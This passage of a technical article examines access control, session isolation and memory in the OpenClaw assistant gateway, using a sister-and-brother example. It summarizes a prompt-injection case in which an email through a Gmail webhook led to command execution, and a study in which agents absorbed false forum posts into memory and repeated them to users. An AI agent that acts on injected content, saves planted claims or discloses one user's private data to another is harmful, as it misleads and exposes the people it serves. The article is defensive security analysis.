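These faults are hard for an owner to notice because genuine messages keep arriving and a test message from an unlisted account is still rejected. Only a forged request would reveal the problem. A gateway is safer if it refuses to start a webhook without a working check, even if some owners find the setup annoying. The secret must also be hard to guess. The developers later limited wrong guesses on the Zalo webhook because an attacker could otherwise keep trying until they guessed a weak secret.

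Some of the 12 disclosure and injection flaws create the reverse problem, in which Sam can't be sure he is talking to Dana's assistant. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an adapter that wrote Telegram bot tokens into its logs. Someone who obtained one of these tokens could pose as the bot, and Sam would see a message from the usual account. Other flaws in this group let crafted text reach the model's context, which is a separate problem from verifying the sender.

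### One identity check for every channel

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the repeated mistakes to adapters that each followed their own platform's conventions, in a project with no shared code for deciding who a sender was or whether a webhook request was genuine. Each adapter's developer made those decisions separately, and many identified senders by the name people see instead of the ID the platform assigns.

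One proposal is a single function, `resolveAllowlistIdentity`, that every adapter would call. It would accept only identifiers that come from the platform and that the user cannot change. The proposal also includes a shared interface for webhook checks, with a common set of tests for every platform. New adapters would have to use both.

The paper goes too far in saying that the shared function would have prevented all 13 allowlist bypasses. Someone would still have to specify the permanent field for each platform, and could get it wrong. The function also would not have stopped private iMessage approvals from counting in groups. But reviewers could have checked one short list of fields instead of searching 15 adapters, and a fix for Telegram would have given them an obvious reason to check Slack. The later flaws fit this diagnosis well, because the same comparison by name remained in several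 adapters after the developers removed it from others.

The proposal makes lists harder to read. Dana recognizes @sam at a glance but can't tell whether a long number belongs to her brother. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which studied OpenClaw's code as of February 2026, warns that its many layers of rules are difficult to understand. An owner can write a valid rule that doesn't do what she meant, and an automated audit may find nothing wrong. An interface could reduce the problem by showing the current name beside each stored ID while comparing only the ID. Even then, a copied display name could mislead the model after the gateway has correctly identified the sender.

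### When the account is genuine but the person is not

Even if Dana has listed the right ID and every webhook check works, a thief could take Sam's unlocked phone and ask Dana's assistant for the tablet receipt. The message would come from Sam's real account, so no adapter could detect anything wrong. The same is true if someone persuades Sam to reveal a login code and takes over his account from another country. Pairing doesn't help, because it shows only that Sam controlled the account on the day Dana approved him.

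A phone number can also pass to someone else. If Sam gives up his number, the phone company may eventually assign it to another customer, who can then register it with WhatsApp while it is still on Dana's list. The new customer probably doesn't know that the assistant exists, so an accident is more likely than an attack. But a thief who persuades the phone company to transfer Sam's number to a new SIM card may know to message the assistant.

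Email needs particular caution because the sender writes the From line, so an adapter that looks only at that address can't tell a forged message from a real one. Mail servers can often check whether a message came through a server that the sender's domain has authorized, and an adapter could reject mail that fails. A successful check confirms only the domain, so mail from Sam's hijacked account would still pass.

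People face these risks whenever they message each other, but Dana might notice that a request doesn't sound like Sam and call him. An assistant that answers within seconds gives her no chance to do that. For requests that could do real harm, she can require confirmation through another channel, although this protects her only if the thief doesn't control that channel too. Limiting what Sam's account can obtain also helps.

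If Sam tells her his phone is gone, Dana should remove him from the lists at once. On Telegram, changes to the lists apply to new messages without a reconnection, according to OpenClaw. But once the gateway has admitted a run, that run keeps its old settings, so she may need to stop it too. She should also check for a pairing approval, which the gateway stores separately from the list she edits by hand.

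It would be worse if someone stole Dana's own phone, because her account is on every list. If she is the command owner, the thief could also approve the agent's requests to run commands. A good screen lock on her phone therefore also protects the files on her home computer.

### A separate number for the assistant

Dana can give the assistant its own WhatsApp number or link it to her personal account, as she would link a laptop. A separate number keeps her personal messages out of the agent's input. According to OpenClaw, it also makes the allowlists clearer and avoids confusion with her messages to herself. OpenClaw's *security and access control* also recommends separate email and GitHub accounts for the assistant. These limit the damage if something goes wrong and let Dana revoke the assistant's access without disrupting her own accounts.

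When the assistant is linked to Dana's own account, OpenClaw's setup program chooses the allowlist policy, adds her number, and turns on a mode in which she gives instructions by messaging herself. This works reasonably well while she is the only user. If she adds her brother Sam, the assistant may treat anything he writes to her as a request and reply from her account, so he can't easily tell whether she or the assistant answered.

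| Event | Separate number | Linked to Dana's account |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger messages Dana | The assistant doesn't receive it | The gateway receives it and has to block it |
| The assistant replies to Sam | Sam sees a separate contact | Sam sees a message from Dana |
| Someone takes over the computer running the assistant | They can use the assistant's WhatsApp account | They can use Dana's WhatsApp account |
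| WhatsApp restricts the account | Dana loses access to the assistant | Dana may lose her own WhatsApp |
| Someone steals Dana's unlocked phone | They can instruct the assistant | They can instruct the assistant |

A post on Damus warns that if the computer is compromised, a linked device exposes the owner's main account. A separate number protects that account, but an intruder might still reach Dana's mail through the assistant's other tools. Hermes Agent also carries a small risk that WhatsApp will restrict the account, because it connects through unofficial software, so Nous Research recommends a dedicated number.

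The main drawback is the work of getting and keeping a mobile number. WhatsApp requires a real one for verification and usually blocks internet-based numbers, according to Clawdbot's *docs*, which predate the project's name change. They suggest using an old Android phone with an eSIM, left on Wi-Fi and plugged in. Dana would also have to keep paying for the number. If she let it lapse and the phone company reassigned it, Sam could send his questions to a stranger.

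Dana can avoid most of this on Telegram and Discord, which both let her create a bot with its own identity. The bot needs no phone number and has no access to her personal chats. She still has to protect the bot's token, since anyone who has it can speak as her assistant.

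## Choosing the conversation a message joins and where the reply goes

After the gateway accepts a message from Sam, it chooses which conversation the message joins. By default, OpenClaw puts Sam's direct messages in the same conversation as Dana's.

### How the gateway computes a session key

The gateway first picks an agent. One installation can run several agents, each with its own workspace and session store, and the owner can write rules that assign people, groups or whole channels to them. According to OpenClaw's *Channel routing* as of October 2026, the most specific rule applies, so a rule for Sam's number overrides one for all of WhatsApp. Dana has one agent, `main`, so every session key on her gateway begins with `agent:main`.

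The rest of the key depends on the type of chat. For a group, the gateway adds the channel and the group's identifier, which gives the club chat a key like `agent:main:whatsapp:group:<id>`. For a Slack or Discord thread, it adds a thread identifier to the channel's key, so each thread has its own session. Topics in a Telegram forum work similarly. For direct messages, the setting `session.dmScope` determines how much information about the sender goes into the key.

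The gateway then continues the session with that key, or starts one if none exists. The model reads the session's transcript along with the new message. When the transcript approaches the limit of what the model can read, the gateway summarizes the older part. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Session management*, as of November 2026, sessions never reset automatically, so something Dana wrote in spring can still influence an answer in autumn. If she types `/new` or `/reset`, the gateway starts a fresh transcript under the same key.

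### Four scopes for direct messages

Dana writes to the assistant on WhatsApp and Telegram, and Sam writes only on WhatsApp. The table gives the keys for their messages under each scope, without the `agent:main:` prefix.

| Scope | Dana on WhatsApp | Dana on Telegram | Sam on WhatsApp | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `main` (default) | `main` | `main` | `main` | 1 |
| `per-peer` | `direct:<Dana's number>` | `direct:<Dana's Telegram ID>` | `direct:<Sam's number>` | 3 |
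| `per-peer`, Dana's identities linked | `direct:dana` | `direct:dana` | `direct:<Sam's number>` | 2 |
| `per-channel-peer` | `whatsapp:direct:<Dana's number>` | `telegram:direct:<Dana's Telegram ID>` | `whatsapp:direct:<Sam's number>` | 3 |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | `whatsapp:default:direct:<Dana's number>` | `telegram:default:direct:<Dana's Telegram ID>` | `whatsapp:default:direct:<Sam's number>` | 3 |

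The formats match the source code that DEV Community quotes. Older documentation, which openclaw.im reproduces, has `dm` in place of `direct`.

OpenClaw's pages define `per-peer` differently. In September, OpenClaw limited it to channels "of the same type," while the November page defines it as one session per sender across channels. The key contains no channel name, which supports the November definition. But the gateway can only compare identifiers, and Dana's phone number on WhatsApp differs from her numeric ID on Telegram. Until she tells the gateway that both belong to her, `per-peer` gives her two sessions, just as `per-channel-peer` does. Leaving out the channel also creates a small risk that different people with the same identifier on two services will share a session. OpenClaw recommends `per-channel-peer`.

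The last scope matters only when the assistant has several accounts on one service. If Dana gave it a second WhatsApp number for the club and Sam wrote to both numbers, his messages would all go to one session under `per-channel-peer`, but to a separate session for each number under `per-account-channel-peer`.

Dana can connect her two identities with `session.identityLinks`, a list that assigns several identifiers to one name. According to it-huset's *Session Management*, the name replaces the sender's identifier in the key, so both her chats get the key `agent:main:direct:dana`. She can find each identifier in the gateway's log when she first writes from that account. Links affect only direct messages.

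The effect of a link under `per-channel-peer` is less clear. openskynet's *Session Management*, a copy of older OpenClaw documentation, describes links as joining a person's channels under all three isolating scopes. But a `per-channel-peer` key still includes `whatsapp` or `telegram`, so replacing the identifier should leave Dana with two different keys. The count of two sessions is reliable only for `per-peer`. After changing either setting, Dana can check which sessions exist by sending a message from each account and running `openclaw sessions --json`.

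Slack has an exception. In its Agent and Assistant views, each new top-level message starts its own thread session, even under `main`.

### What Sam could learn or influence

Suppose the scope is `main` and Dana asks the assistant on Telegram to explain a letter from her doctor. The next day, her brother Sam asks on WhatsApp whether Dana has a busy week. The letter is still in the model's transcript, so the model might mention the appointment without Sam asking about her health or the assistant searching her mail again. OpenClaw warns about this case with an example in which two users, Alice and Bob, share context and Alice's private messages become visible to Bob.

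Sam can also influence what the assistant does for Dana. If he mentions that their father's birthday dinner has moved to Saturday, and Dana later asks the assistant to put the dinner in her calendar, it may well use Saturday. That would usually be helpful, but if Sam is mistaken or a thief has his phone, Dana could end up with the wrong date because of a message she never saw. They also share a queue, so his request may have to wait for hers. Unless Dana has set up a separate list of people who may use slash commands, being admitted also lets Sam use them, so he could apparently type `/new` and end her conversation along with his.

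Under `per-channel-peer`, the transcript for Sam's messages contains only his own exchanges with the assistant. But Dana's conversation doesn't carry over between apps. If she finds the receipt on WhatsApp and then writes "send it to Sam" on Telegram, the Telegram transcript doesn't include the receipt, so the model has to look for it or ask what she means.

Linking Dana's accounts under `per-peer` restores the continuity without bringing Sam back in. But someone who takes over her Telegram account then joins the conversation she has been having on WhatsApp. A wrong entry is worse, because if Dana puts Sam's number under her own name, she merges his messages with hers.

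Dana could also get two sessions without links, because a routing rule can set a different scope for the people it matches. She could keep `main` as the general setting and isolate only Sam, but the next person she admits would then join her conversation unless she remembered to add another rule. She would do better to make `per-channel-peer` the general setting and write rules that return her own two accounts to `main`. If she then forgot a rule, her accounts might not share a conversation, but nobody else would join hers.

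Changing the scope doesn't separate messages that are already mixed. Sam's earlier messages stay in the main transcript until Dana resets the session, and the old transcript remains searchable even after the reset, according to OpenClaw's *The main session*. Notes the assistant saved to long-term memory can also remain after the session ends.

Group chats have separate sessions by default, so Dana's private conversation isn't in the model's transcript when a club member asks something. The main session receives short notices of group activity, which are included in the model's context the next time it runs there. Dana could set `session.groupScope` to `main` to bring every group into her main conversation, or use a routing rule to bring in just one. This can make sense for a small team that wants one shared assistant, but in the club's case it would put her private messages in the model's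 context for every answer the members read.

### For and against a shared default

OpenClaw justifies `main` on the grounds that OpenClaw is a personal agent first. With a shared session, Dana can ask something on her phone, follow up from her laptop, and get an answer that takes both messages into account. If only she can write to the assistant, sharing the session gives nobody else access to anything, and separate sessions would just prevent the assistant from using context from her other conversations.

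The argument against sharing a session by default begins when Dana approves Sam, because the risk changes but pairing leaves the session scope as it was. `openclaw security audit` recommends isolation when it detects direct messages from several people, but Dana has to run it. Wrongly sharing a session is also harder to notice than wrongly isolating one. A lone owner with isolated sessions soon sees that the assistant has lost track of the conversation, whereas an owner with a shared session may never learn what the assistant told her brother. This favours isolation as the default, or at least a question about the scope when the owner approves a second sender.

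Direct chats share one session by default in all the dated OpenClaw documentation from 2026. In the January 4 version of OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026), no setting can separate them. On January 16, OpenClaw added `dmScope`, which lets owners separate the chats, but its default value, `main`, keeps them in one session. The April documentation has the same default and the warning about Alice and Bob. In September, the setup program still left the scope unset unless the owner had chosen one, so `main` applied. The November page again lists `main` as the default.

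rsclaw, an agent engine compatible with OpenClaw, uses the same kinds of session key but has the opposite default, which is `per-channel-peer` in version 2026.5.1.

### Why a session key grants no permission

A session key contains no secret, so anyone who knows Sam's phone number and the format in the table can write out his key. Having the key doesn't prove who someone is, so OpenClaw takes no action on reports that treat it as a login credential.

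Predictable keys do little harm as long as the gateway computes them itself. GitLab lists an advisory for versions of OpenClaw whose gateway accepted keys from outside. OpenClaw can receive messages from other programs through hooks, which are web addresses that require a token. The affected versions also let the caller name the session, so a program that Dana had authorized to report a finished download could have placed its message in her private conversation. The gateway treated permission to use the hook as permission to use every session behind it.

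Even when several people share a transcript, OpenClaw computes a second key for direct messages from outside. It uses this key to apply tool policy and sandbox rules, so that it doesn't treat those messages like runs that Dana starts on the machine itself.

### Tools that reach other sessions

An agent can look beyond the session it is running in. OpenClaw's *Session tools*, as of November 2026, describes tools for several kinds of access:

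- `sessions_list` returns the sessions that exist, with their channels, titles and current status.
- `sessions_search` finds words in past messages and returns the matching excerpts.
- `sessions_history` returns the transcript of one session. It leaves out tool results by default, but the agent can ask for them.
- `sessions_send` starts a run in another session with a message from this one, and can wait for the answer.

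The history tool doesn't mask secrets, so if Dana once pasted a password into her chat, the tool can return it in full. It shortens long blocks of text to 4,000 characters and caps the whole result at 80 KB, but a password or a diagnosis fits within those limits.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* gives gateway-wide reach as the default for these tools in September 2026, and giving each sender a separate session doesn't change that reach. Isolation still helps because Dana's messages are no longer in the model's context when Sam writes. The model has to make a tool call to get them, which makes accidental disclosure less likely but doesn't prevent deliberate disclosure.

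This default did change. According to documentation from February 2026, OpenClaw limited the tools to the current session and the sessions it had started, and an agent could reach other agents' sessions only if the owner enabled it. An owner who gave her brother a separate session in February and never changed the tool settings would presumably have got the wider access with a later update.

OpenClaw's view of the risk seems to have shifted. GitLab lists an advisory that session tools could expose one user's transcripts to others sharing the same agent, with limited practical impact where everyone trusts one another. By September, OpenClaw listed gateway-wide access among the things it doesn't consider a vulnerability, which is consistent with its single trust boundary per gateway. But someone who reads that `per-channel-peer` isolates direct messages could easily expect more isolation than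 the setting provides.

The setting `tools.sessions.visibility` narrows the reach. Suppose Dana's accounts use the main session and Sam has his own, both under the same agent.

| Visibility | A tool call in Sam's session can read | A tool call in Dana's main session can read |
|---|---|---|
| `self` | Sam's session | The main session |
| `tree` | Sam's session and any it started | Every session of this agent, including Sam's |
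| `agent` | Every session of this agent, including Dana's | Every session of this agent, including Sam's |
| `all` (default) | Every session on the gateway | Every session on the gateway |

The `agent` setting does not keep Sam out of Dana's transcript, because both sessions belong to the same agent. Dana needs `tree` or `self`. With `tree`, she can still ask from her main session what Sam wanted, but he can't ask from his session about hers. This works only if Sam has his own session. If he shares the main one, he also gets its wider access.

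Owners with several agents can also restrict which agents reach one another. They can turn cross-agent access off or list the agents allowed to use it, and both the calling agent and the target must be on the list. An empty list, like no list, allows access between all agents. If deleting an agent removes the last name from the list, access opens to all the remaining agents, and OpenClaw advises checking the list after every deletion.

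An owner can let one agent send messages to another while blocking its tools from reading the other agent's history, but the receiving agent can still put private information in its answer. Each session also has one preference for sending messages to other sessions and one for receiving them, though neither hides chat history. Each preference can be set to Always, Ask or Never, and starts at Always. Under Ask, a person has to approve the message in the browser interface before it enters the other session.

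A sandbox also limits the reach of session tools. By default, a sandboxed session can read only the sessions it started, whatever the general setting is. But an agent outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed session's transcript. If Dana wants to keep Sam's agent from reading her messages, she should sandbox his runs, since sandboxing her own wouldn't stop it.

None of these settings restricts other tools. The gateway keeps its transcripts in a database file in the owner's home directory, and an agent with an unrestricted shell under the same user account could open that file directly. Setting the visibility to `self` therefore blocks the easy way to read other transcripts, but Sam's runs could still read them if they have such a shell on the host.

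Dana can hide a conversation from every cross-session tool by starting an incognito thread, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours or when the gateway restarts. Incognito threads are available only in the browser interface, so she can't start one from WhatsApp. The agent keeps its normal tools in these threads, so it can still save something to a file, and the model provider still processes every message.

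Anthropic takes a narrower approach to contact between sessions in Claude Code. One session can send another text that Claude writes for the purpose, but not its conversation history or files. Claude could still include something private in that text, but the receiving session can't use this feature to browse the sender's transcript.

### Replies and the last known route

OpenClaw sends each reply back to the channel the message came from, and the model doesn't choose where it goes. Even when Dana and Sam share the main session, each gets replies to their own messages in their own chat. If Dana brings a group into the main session, replies to group messages still appear in the group.

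An agent may send a message that doesn't answer an immediate request, such as the result of a background job that finishes hours later. The gateway stores a delivery route with each session and can reuse it for these messages. If Dana and Sam share a session, a message from Sam could replace Dana's chat as the stored route, and a later result meant for her could go to him.

OpenClaw tries to prevent this by inferring who the owner is and ignoring route changes from anyone else. It can infer an owner only if the channel's `allowFrom` list contains exactly one entry other than an asterisk and that entry identifies a specific sender. While Dana's number is the only one on the WhatsApp list, the rule can protect her. If she adds Sam's number by hand, which she has to do if she switches from pairing to a fixed allowlist, the gateway no longer infers an owner, and she loses the protection just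 when a second regular user makes it necessary.

Giving Sam his own session solves the problem more reliably, because his messages then update only that session's route. Dana can check the result by asking the agent for the session's status. The status tool shows where the session began, which route the current run is using, and which route the gateway has stored for later.

### Sending to other people and channels

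When Dana asks the assistant to send Sam the receipt, an ordinary reply would go to Dana, so the assistant uses the `message` tool and names a channel and a recipient. `sessions_send` would be the wrong choice because it starts a run in Sam's session instead of sending Sam a message.

The gateway does a limited check of the recipient. If the agent has chosen WhatsApp but gives a target marked as a Telegram account, the send fails. The check can't detect that the agent has picked the wrong Sam from Dana's contacts, because both Sams' numbers are valid on WhatsApp.

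OpenClaw also has tools that list the assistant's known conversations and send a message to one of them. Only the owner can use these tools, because they send with the gateway's credentials for each channel. The `message` tool uses the same credentials, but as of November 2026, OpenClaw by default lets any agent that has this tool send across conversations and channels. Unless Dana's tool policy removes the tool from Sam's runs, he may be able to have the assistant write to the club, or to her employer on Slack, from an account that people associate with her.

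OpenClaw's rule on sending messages between services was stricter in spring. A test file for version 2026.3.22 checks that a run bound to Slack can't send to Telegram unless the owner has set `allowAcrossProviders`. A second setting, `allowWithinProvider`, controls messages to other chats on the same service, which the gateway in the test blocks only if the owner has turned the setting off. Owners who want to restrict messages between services now have to configure that themselves.

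Dana wants a rule that depends on who is asking, but both settings depend only on where the message is going. Under the March default, she could ask on WhatsApp for the receipt to go to Sam on WhatsApp, but the same request from Telegram would fail. Sam could still have the assistant write to the club's WhatsApp group, since that stays within one service. If she also blocked messages within a service, she would stop both Sam's message and her own receipt request.

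The test file also contains a less drastic measure. When the assistant sends a message to a different chat, it can add a label naming the chat it came from. The label could help the recipient recognize that the assistant sent the message at someone else's request, but it wouldn't stop a message from reaching the wrong person.

### The wrong account and the wrong audience

A gateway can also match a message to the wrong account before the message reaches any session. GitLab lists an advisory about this for OpenClaw's Google Chat adapter, which affects owners with more than one Google Chat account on the same gateway. If two accounts used the same web address for incoming messages and a request passed the authenticity check for both, the gateway could take the first match. It could then apply a work account's access rules and conversation context to a message meant for a family account.

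`per-account-channel-peer` wouldn't have prevented this fault, because the gateway would have put the wrong account into the key. The fault required an unusual setup, and GitLab's summary doesn't report any message reaching the wrong person. An owner can avoid the ambiguity by giving each account its own address. A gateway can also refuse any request that matches two accounts, which is safer than choosing one.

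Private information can also reach a group without any such fault, as in the early incident with the home-directory listing. If the request came from that group, OpenClaw sent the reply where its rules say it should, and the mistake was listing the files for that audience. File names alone can reveal an employer, an illness or the software on the machine, even to people who can't open the files.

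Separate sessions wouldn't have helped, because the listing came from a tool, not an earlier conversation. Dana can ask for her files in a private chat, where only she sees the reply. If club members are allowed to use the assistant in the group, she also needs to disable the file tools there.

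## What memory and background runs carry from one channel to another

If Dana gives Sam his own session, her chat is no longer in the transcript when he writes. But the assistant also keeps notes, which all of the agent's sessions share. Suppose it noted Dana's Thursday appointment after she asked about her doctor's letter. When Sam asks whether she has a busy week, the appointment may be in the model's context even though the letter isn't.

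### Where text can stay

A session has a transcript, and a step called compaction replaces the older part of it with a summary. The agent's other memory is mostly in ordinary text files in its workspace. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, as of November 2026, describes dated files for daily notes, `MEMORY.md` for lasting facts and decisions, and `USER.md` for the owner's preferences. Other files, such as `SOUL.md` for the assistant's personality and `AGENTS.md` for its rules, hold standing instructions. The agent can edit all of these files during a session, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

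| Store | Who can cause a write | Which sessions read it | Record of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Anyone whose message joins the session, and anyone whose text a tool brings in | That session, and others through session tools | Separate entries for messages and tool results |
| Summary after compaction | The same people, through the model that writes the summary | That session | Only what the model mentions |
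| Daily notes | The same people, through notes the agent makes | Today's and yesterday's load after `/new` or `/reset`; memory search finds older ones | A label in the memory index |
| `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` | Anyone who gets the agent to edit them; a background job also adds to `MEMORY.md` | New sessions, with unclear limits for groups | A label that can block the whole file |
| Other instruction files | Anyone who gets the agent to edit them | New sessions | OpenClaw's memory page describes none |

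The agent also takes notes without being asked. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs an extra turn in which the model saves important facts to the day's note, in case the summary leaves them out. This memory flush is on by default as of November 2026. It works on a private copy of the conversation, so nobody in the chat sees it. If Sam has mentioned that their father's birthday dinner is now on Saturday, the flush can save that, whether he wrote in the main session or in his own.

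A background job called dreaming later moves selected material into `MEMORY.md`, and it too runs by default. According to OpenClaw, one phase gathers lines from recent notes and redacted transcripts and removes duplicates, and another looks for recurring themes. Only the "deep" phase, which scores the candidates, writes to `MEMORY.md`. To be added, a candidate must have come up often enough and in response to different enough searches. Neither test measures accuracy, so a wrong dinner date that comes up in several conversations would do well on both.

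OpenClaw therefore also checks where a candidate came from. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes four labels:

- `owner`, for what the owner typed in a trusted channel.
- `agent`, for what the agent derived from the owner's text.
- `untrusted`, for material from web pages, tool output or non-owners in group chats.
- `system`, for the program's own prompts.

Dreaming never promotes material with the last two labels. The gateway stores the labels in database columns, so adding text to a note that names Dana as its author can't improve its label. The definition of `untrusted` includes non-owners in groups but doesn't mention them in direct messages, so it is less certain how the gateway would label Sam's direct messages.

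If the gateway has recorded `MEMORY.md` or `USER.md` itself as untrusted, it leaves the whole file out of the model's automatic context and logs a warning. This stops a bad line from spreading, but it also keeps the rest of the file from the model. One careless edit from the club chat could leave the assistant without any of Dana's standing decisions until she repairs the file. The command `openclaw doctor` lists each blocked file and the session that last wrote to it. The record keeps only the latest write, so an earlier session may have caused the problem.

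### One memory behind separate sessions

OpenClaw's documentation has changed on which sessions load `MEMORY.md`. On January 17, 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) described the file as loading only in the main private session, never in groups. In April, OpenClaw (2026) described it as loading at the start of every direct-message session. The November page describes it as loading at the start of "a session" and lists no exception for groups.

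The April wording affects Sam more than the club. A separate session for Sam would have kept him away from Dana's long-term notes under the January rule, but not under the April rule. An owner who followed OpenClaw's advice to isolate direct messages would have separated the transcripts, but both sessions would still have loaded the same `MEMORY.md`.

According to OpenClaw, recall in version 2026.8.1 stays within one agent's private conversations and respects explicit isolation and access policy. That should keep recalled notes out of the club chat. But Dana and Sam each have a private chat with the same agent, so a note from one chat may turn up in the other unless a narrower policy prevents it.

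To check her own installation, Dana can send `/context list` in the club chat, which shows the files the gateway has loaded and their sizes, and she can ask Sam to do the same in his chat. Even if `MEMORY.md` isn't listed, it is still on the disk, and a run with file tools or a shell could open it.

Daily notes can carry information between channels by accident. As of November 2026, the notes for today and yesterday load when someone types `/new` or `/reset` with no other text. If Sam types `/new` for a clean start, he may load the agent's note from an hour earlier about the doctor's letter. His remark about the dinner can reach Dana's session in the same way. When she then asks the assistant to put the dinner in her calendar, it enters it for Saturday, even though their sessions never shared a message.

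### Runs that no person starts

A heartbeat is a run that starts on a timer. As of October 2026, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The gateway sends the model a fixed prompt as a user message. By default, the run joins the agent's main session, so the model has Dana's conversation in its context, and Sam's too if he shares that session.

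A heartbeat has no sender, so no sender check applies. It is an ordinary agent run with the agent's usual credentials, so the model has the same access when it acts on text it finds during the run as when it acts on a request from Dana.

If the model finds something worth reporting, the gateway sends it to the owner's direct messages and, by default, never to a group. It treats the first specific entry in the list of command owners as the owner or, if there is none, uses an entry in the channel's `allowFrom` list. Dana should therefore name herself as command owner. Otherwise, if Sam's number comes first on her WhatsApp list, her alerts could go to him.

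Scheduled jobs do similar work on their own timetables. OpenClaw now recommends that owners create a separate job for each recurring check, such as going through the inbox, instead of relying on the heartbeat. A job can have its own session or join the main session if it needs the conversation. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide to the program, gives the session key as `cron:` followed by the job's identifier. A job runs with the agent's access long after whoever requested it has left the chat. If Sam's runs include the scheduling tool, he could ask for a job that searches Dana's mail every Monday, and the gateway wouldn't check each run against the list that admitted him.

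Other programs can start runs through webhooks. According to the same guide, these runs get a key beginning with `hook:`. A webhook can also wake an existing session, and as of October 2026 the run then gets that session's history, permissions and reply route. The webhook's token identifies the program that called, but not who wrote the text that the program passed on.

In February 2026, the security researcher veganmosfet showed in *BrokenClaw Part 1* that an email arriving through OpenClaw's Gmail webhook could lead to commands running on the owner's machine without anyone clicking anything. The gateway had put the email into the model's context in the user role, which it also uses for the owner's requests. veganmosfet asked the developers to use the tool role for such mail, which would at least mark it as material the agent had fetched. veganmosfet also noted that OpenClaw was behaving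 as designed and documented.

Memory can also start a run. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* described an optional feature that infers follow-ups from conversation. If someone mentions an interview tomorrow, a hidden background pass can store a plan to ask how it went, and a later heartbeat delivers the question. OpenClaw limits each plan to one agent and one channel. If "channel" means the whole messaging service, that limit doesn't separate Dana from Sam, because they use the same service.

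### The HEARTBEAT study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University, studied what happens when heartbeats share a session with the owner's conversation. In their example, an agent checking email in the background reads a message, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens the message. Days later, she asks the agent to install the software, and it picks that version.

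They divide this into exposure, memory and behavior. Exposure happens when the heartbeat run reads the claim. The claim can then stay in short-term memory (the session's context) or enter long-term memory if the agent writes it to a file. Behavior is what the agent later tells its owner or does for them. The email in this example contains no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would not flag it.

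To test the pathway, the researchers used Moltbook's open-source code to build MissClaw, a private copy of the Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment. Because the copy was private, no real agent saw the false posts. Each run started with a fresh forum so that it wouldn't be affected by earlier runs. The researchers gave five OpenClaw agents different personalities, from Bold to Skeptical, but the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

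Each of the nine cases paired a misleading post with a user question on the same subject. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three favored the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services, and three promoted academic papers that don't exist. Another run of Haiku 4.5 assessed whether each answer had followed the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments.

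The three figures in the paper's abstract come from different measurements, each under the conditions that gave the highest result.

| Highest rate | What it measures | Conditions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Answers in the same session that followed the false claim | Bold personality; a moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed | 17% for the Skeptical personality |
| 91% | Runs in which the agent saved the false claim to long-term memory | The user asked it to review the whole session and save useful findings in `MEMORY.md` | 27% after a casual hint; 0% with no request |
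| 76% | Answers in a new session that followed the false claim | The same request to save; no web search | 42% with web search available |

The 61% is the average over the three subjects for the most easily misled agent. The average across all five personalities under the same conditions was about 47%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the author's rank. A single comment expressing doubt sharply reduced the effect, even when a moderator had written the post. An ordinary user's post still misled many agents when every comment supported it, and anyone who can open several accounts can write those comments themselves.

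Web search didn't reliably help in the same session. The Bold agent's overall rate was 61% with or without it, although its rate on the financial questions rose from 67% to 92% with search. Those two percentages would fit eight and eleven out of twelve runs, so the rise could be chance. The agents could choose whether to search, and sometimes didn't.

In the second experiment, the agents read the post and worked on unrelated tasks before the user asked them to save what they had learned. None of the requests mentioned the post, but the save rate varied with their wording, from 27% for the casual hint to 40%, 64% and 91% for the others. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each wording, one for each personality in each case. On that count, the agents given the last wording saved the claim in 41 runs and later followed it in 34, which is 76% of all 45 runs, including those in which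 the agent had saved nothing false.

No agent wrote the claim to long-term memory without a request to save. Heartbeats alone brought it only into the shared session, and the owner's routine request to save then made it permanent. The paper gives no separate rate for the automatic flush before compaction, which can save text without a request.

The financial cases are the weakest evidence of a fault in the model. The services were fictional, so the agent had no information about them except the posts, and an adviser who has read only one side will probably repeat it. The agent failed by not telling the user how little information it had. In the software cases, public security advisories listed the flaws, but the agents recommended the vulnerable version in 60% of runs even when web search was available and the request to save was at its strongest.

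In the third experiment, the misleading post was one of twenty in a growing feed. The highest save rate fell to 29%, and the share of answers in a new session that followed the claim fell to 18%, or 11% with web search. These figures are the better guide for a heartbeat that skims a busy forum. A message sent to Dana's inbox is closer to the second experiment, because the sender can write a message that the assistant will read in isolation. The researchers tested only one model family, so neither experiment gives a rate for other models.

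### OpenClaw after January 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of January 24, 2026. On February 16, a developer proposed a fix, included in a later release, that removes a heartbeat from the transcript if the agent ended it by reporting that nothing needed attention. For those heartbeats, the fix should block much of the effect measured in the first experiment, because the text the agent read would no longer be in the transcript when the owner asked her question. Heartbeats that produced an alert stay in the transcript, and the researchers argue that the shared session remains the real problem. They didn't repeat the tests on the fixed version.

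According to OpenClaw's October page, the browser interface hides quiet heartbeats, but the underlying transcript can still contain them "for audit/replay". The page doesn't make clear whether the model reads them again. A heartbeat that ends without an alert can also leave a short note for the model to see when Dana next sends a message.

On March 14, 2026, the developers added a setting called `isolatedSession`, which starts each heartbeat in a new session with no conversation history. The change note in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026) gives cost as the reason. A heartbeat that used about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for, would use only 2,000 to 5,000. As of October 2026, the setting is still off by default.

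Other changes since January also reduce the risk. The January prompt already included an instruction not to infer tasks from old chats, and the current one adds an instruction to set up recurring tasks as scheduled jobs, which can run in their own sessions. Dreaming's origin check should keep a forum post out of `MEMORY.md`. But one change increases the risk. In April, OpenClaw started a new session every day at 4 a.m. by default, but by November sessions no longer reset automatically. Text that a heartbeat brings into the main session can now stay there for weeks if the conversation is short enough to avoid compaction.

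The study's percentages therefore don't describe a current installation, and nobody has published a comparable measurement with the newer safeguards in place. The study still shows that a false claim can travel from a background run into an owner's files without any instruction to the model.

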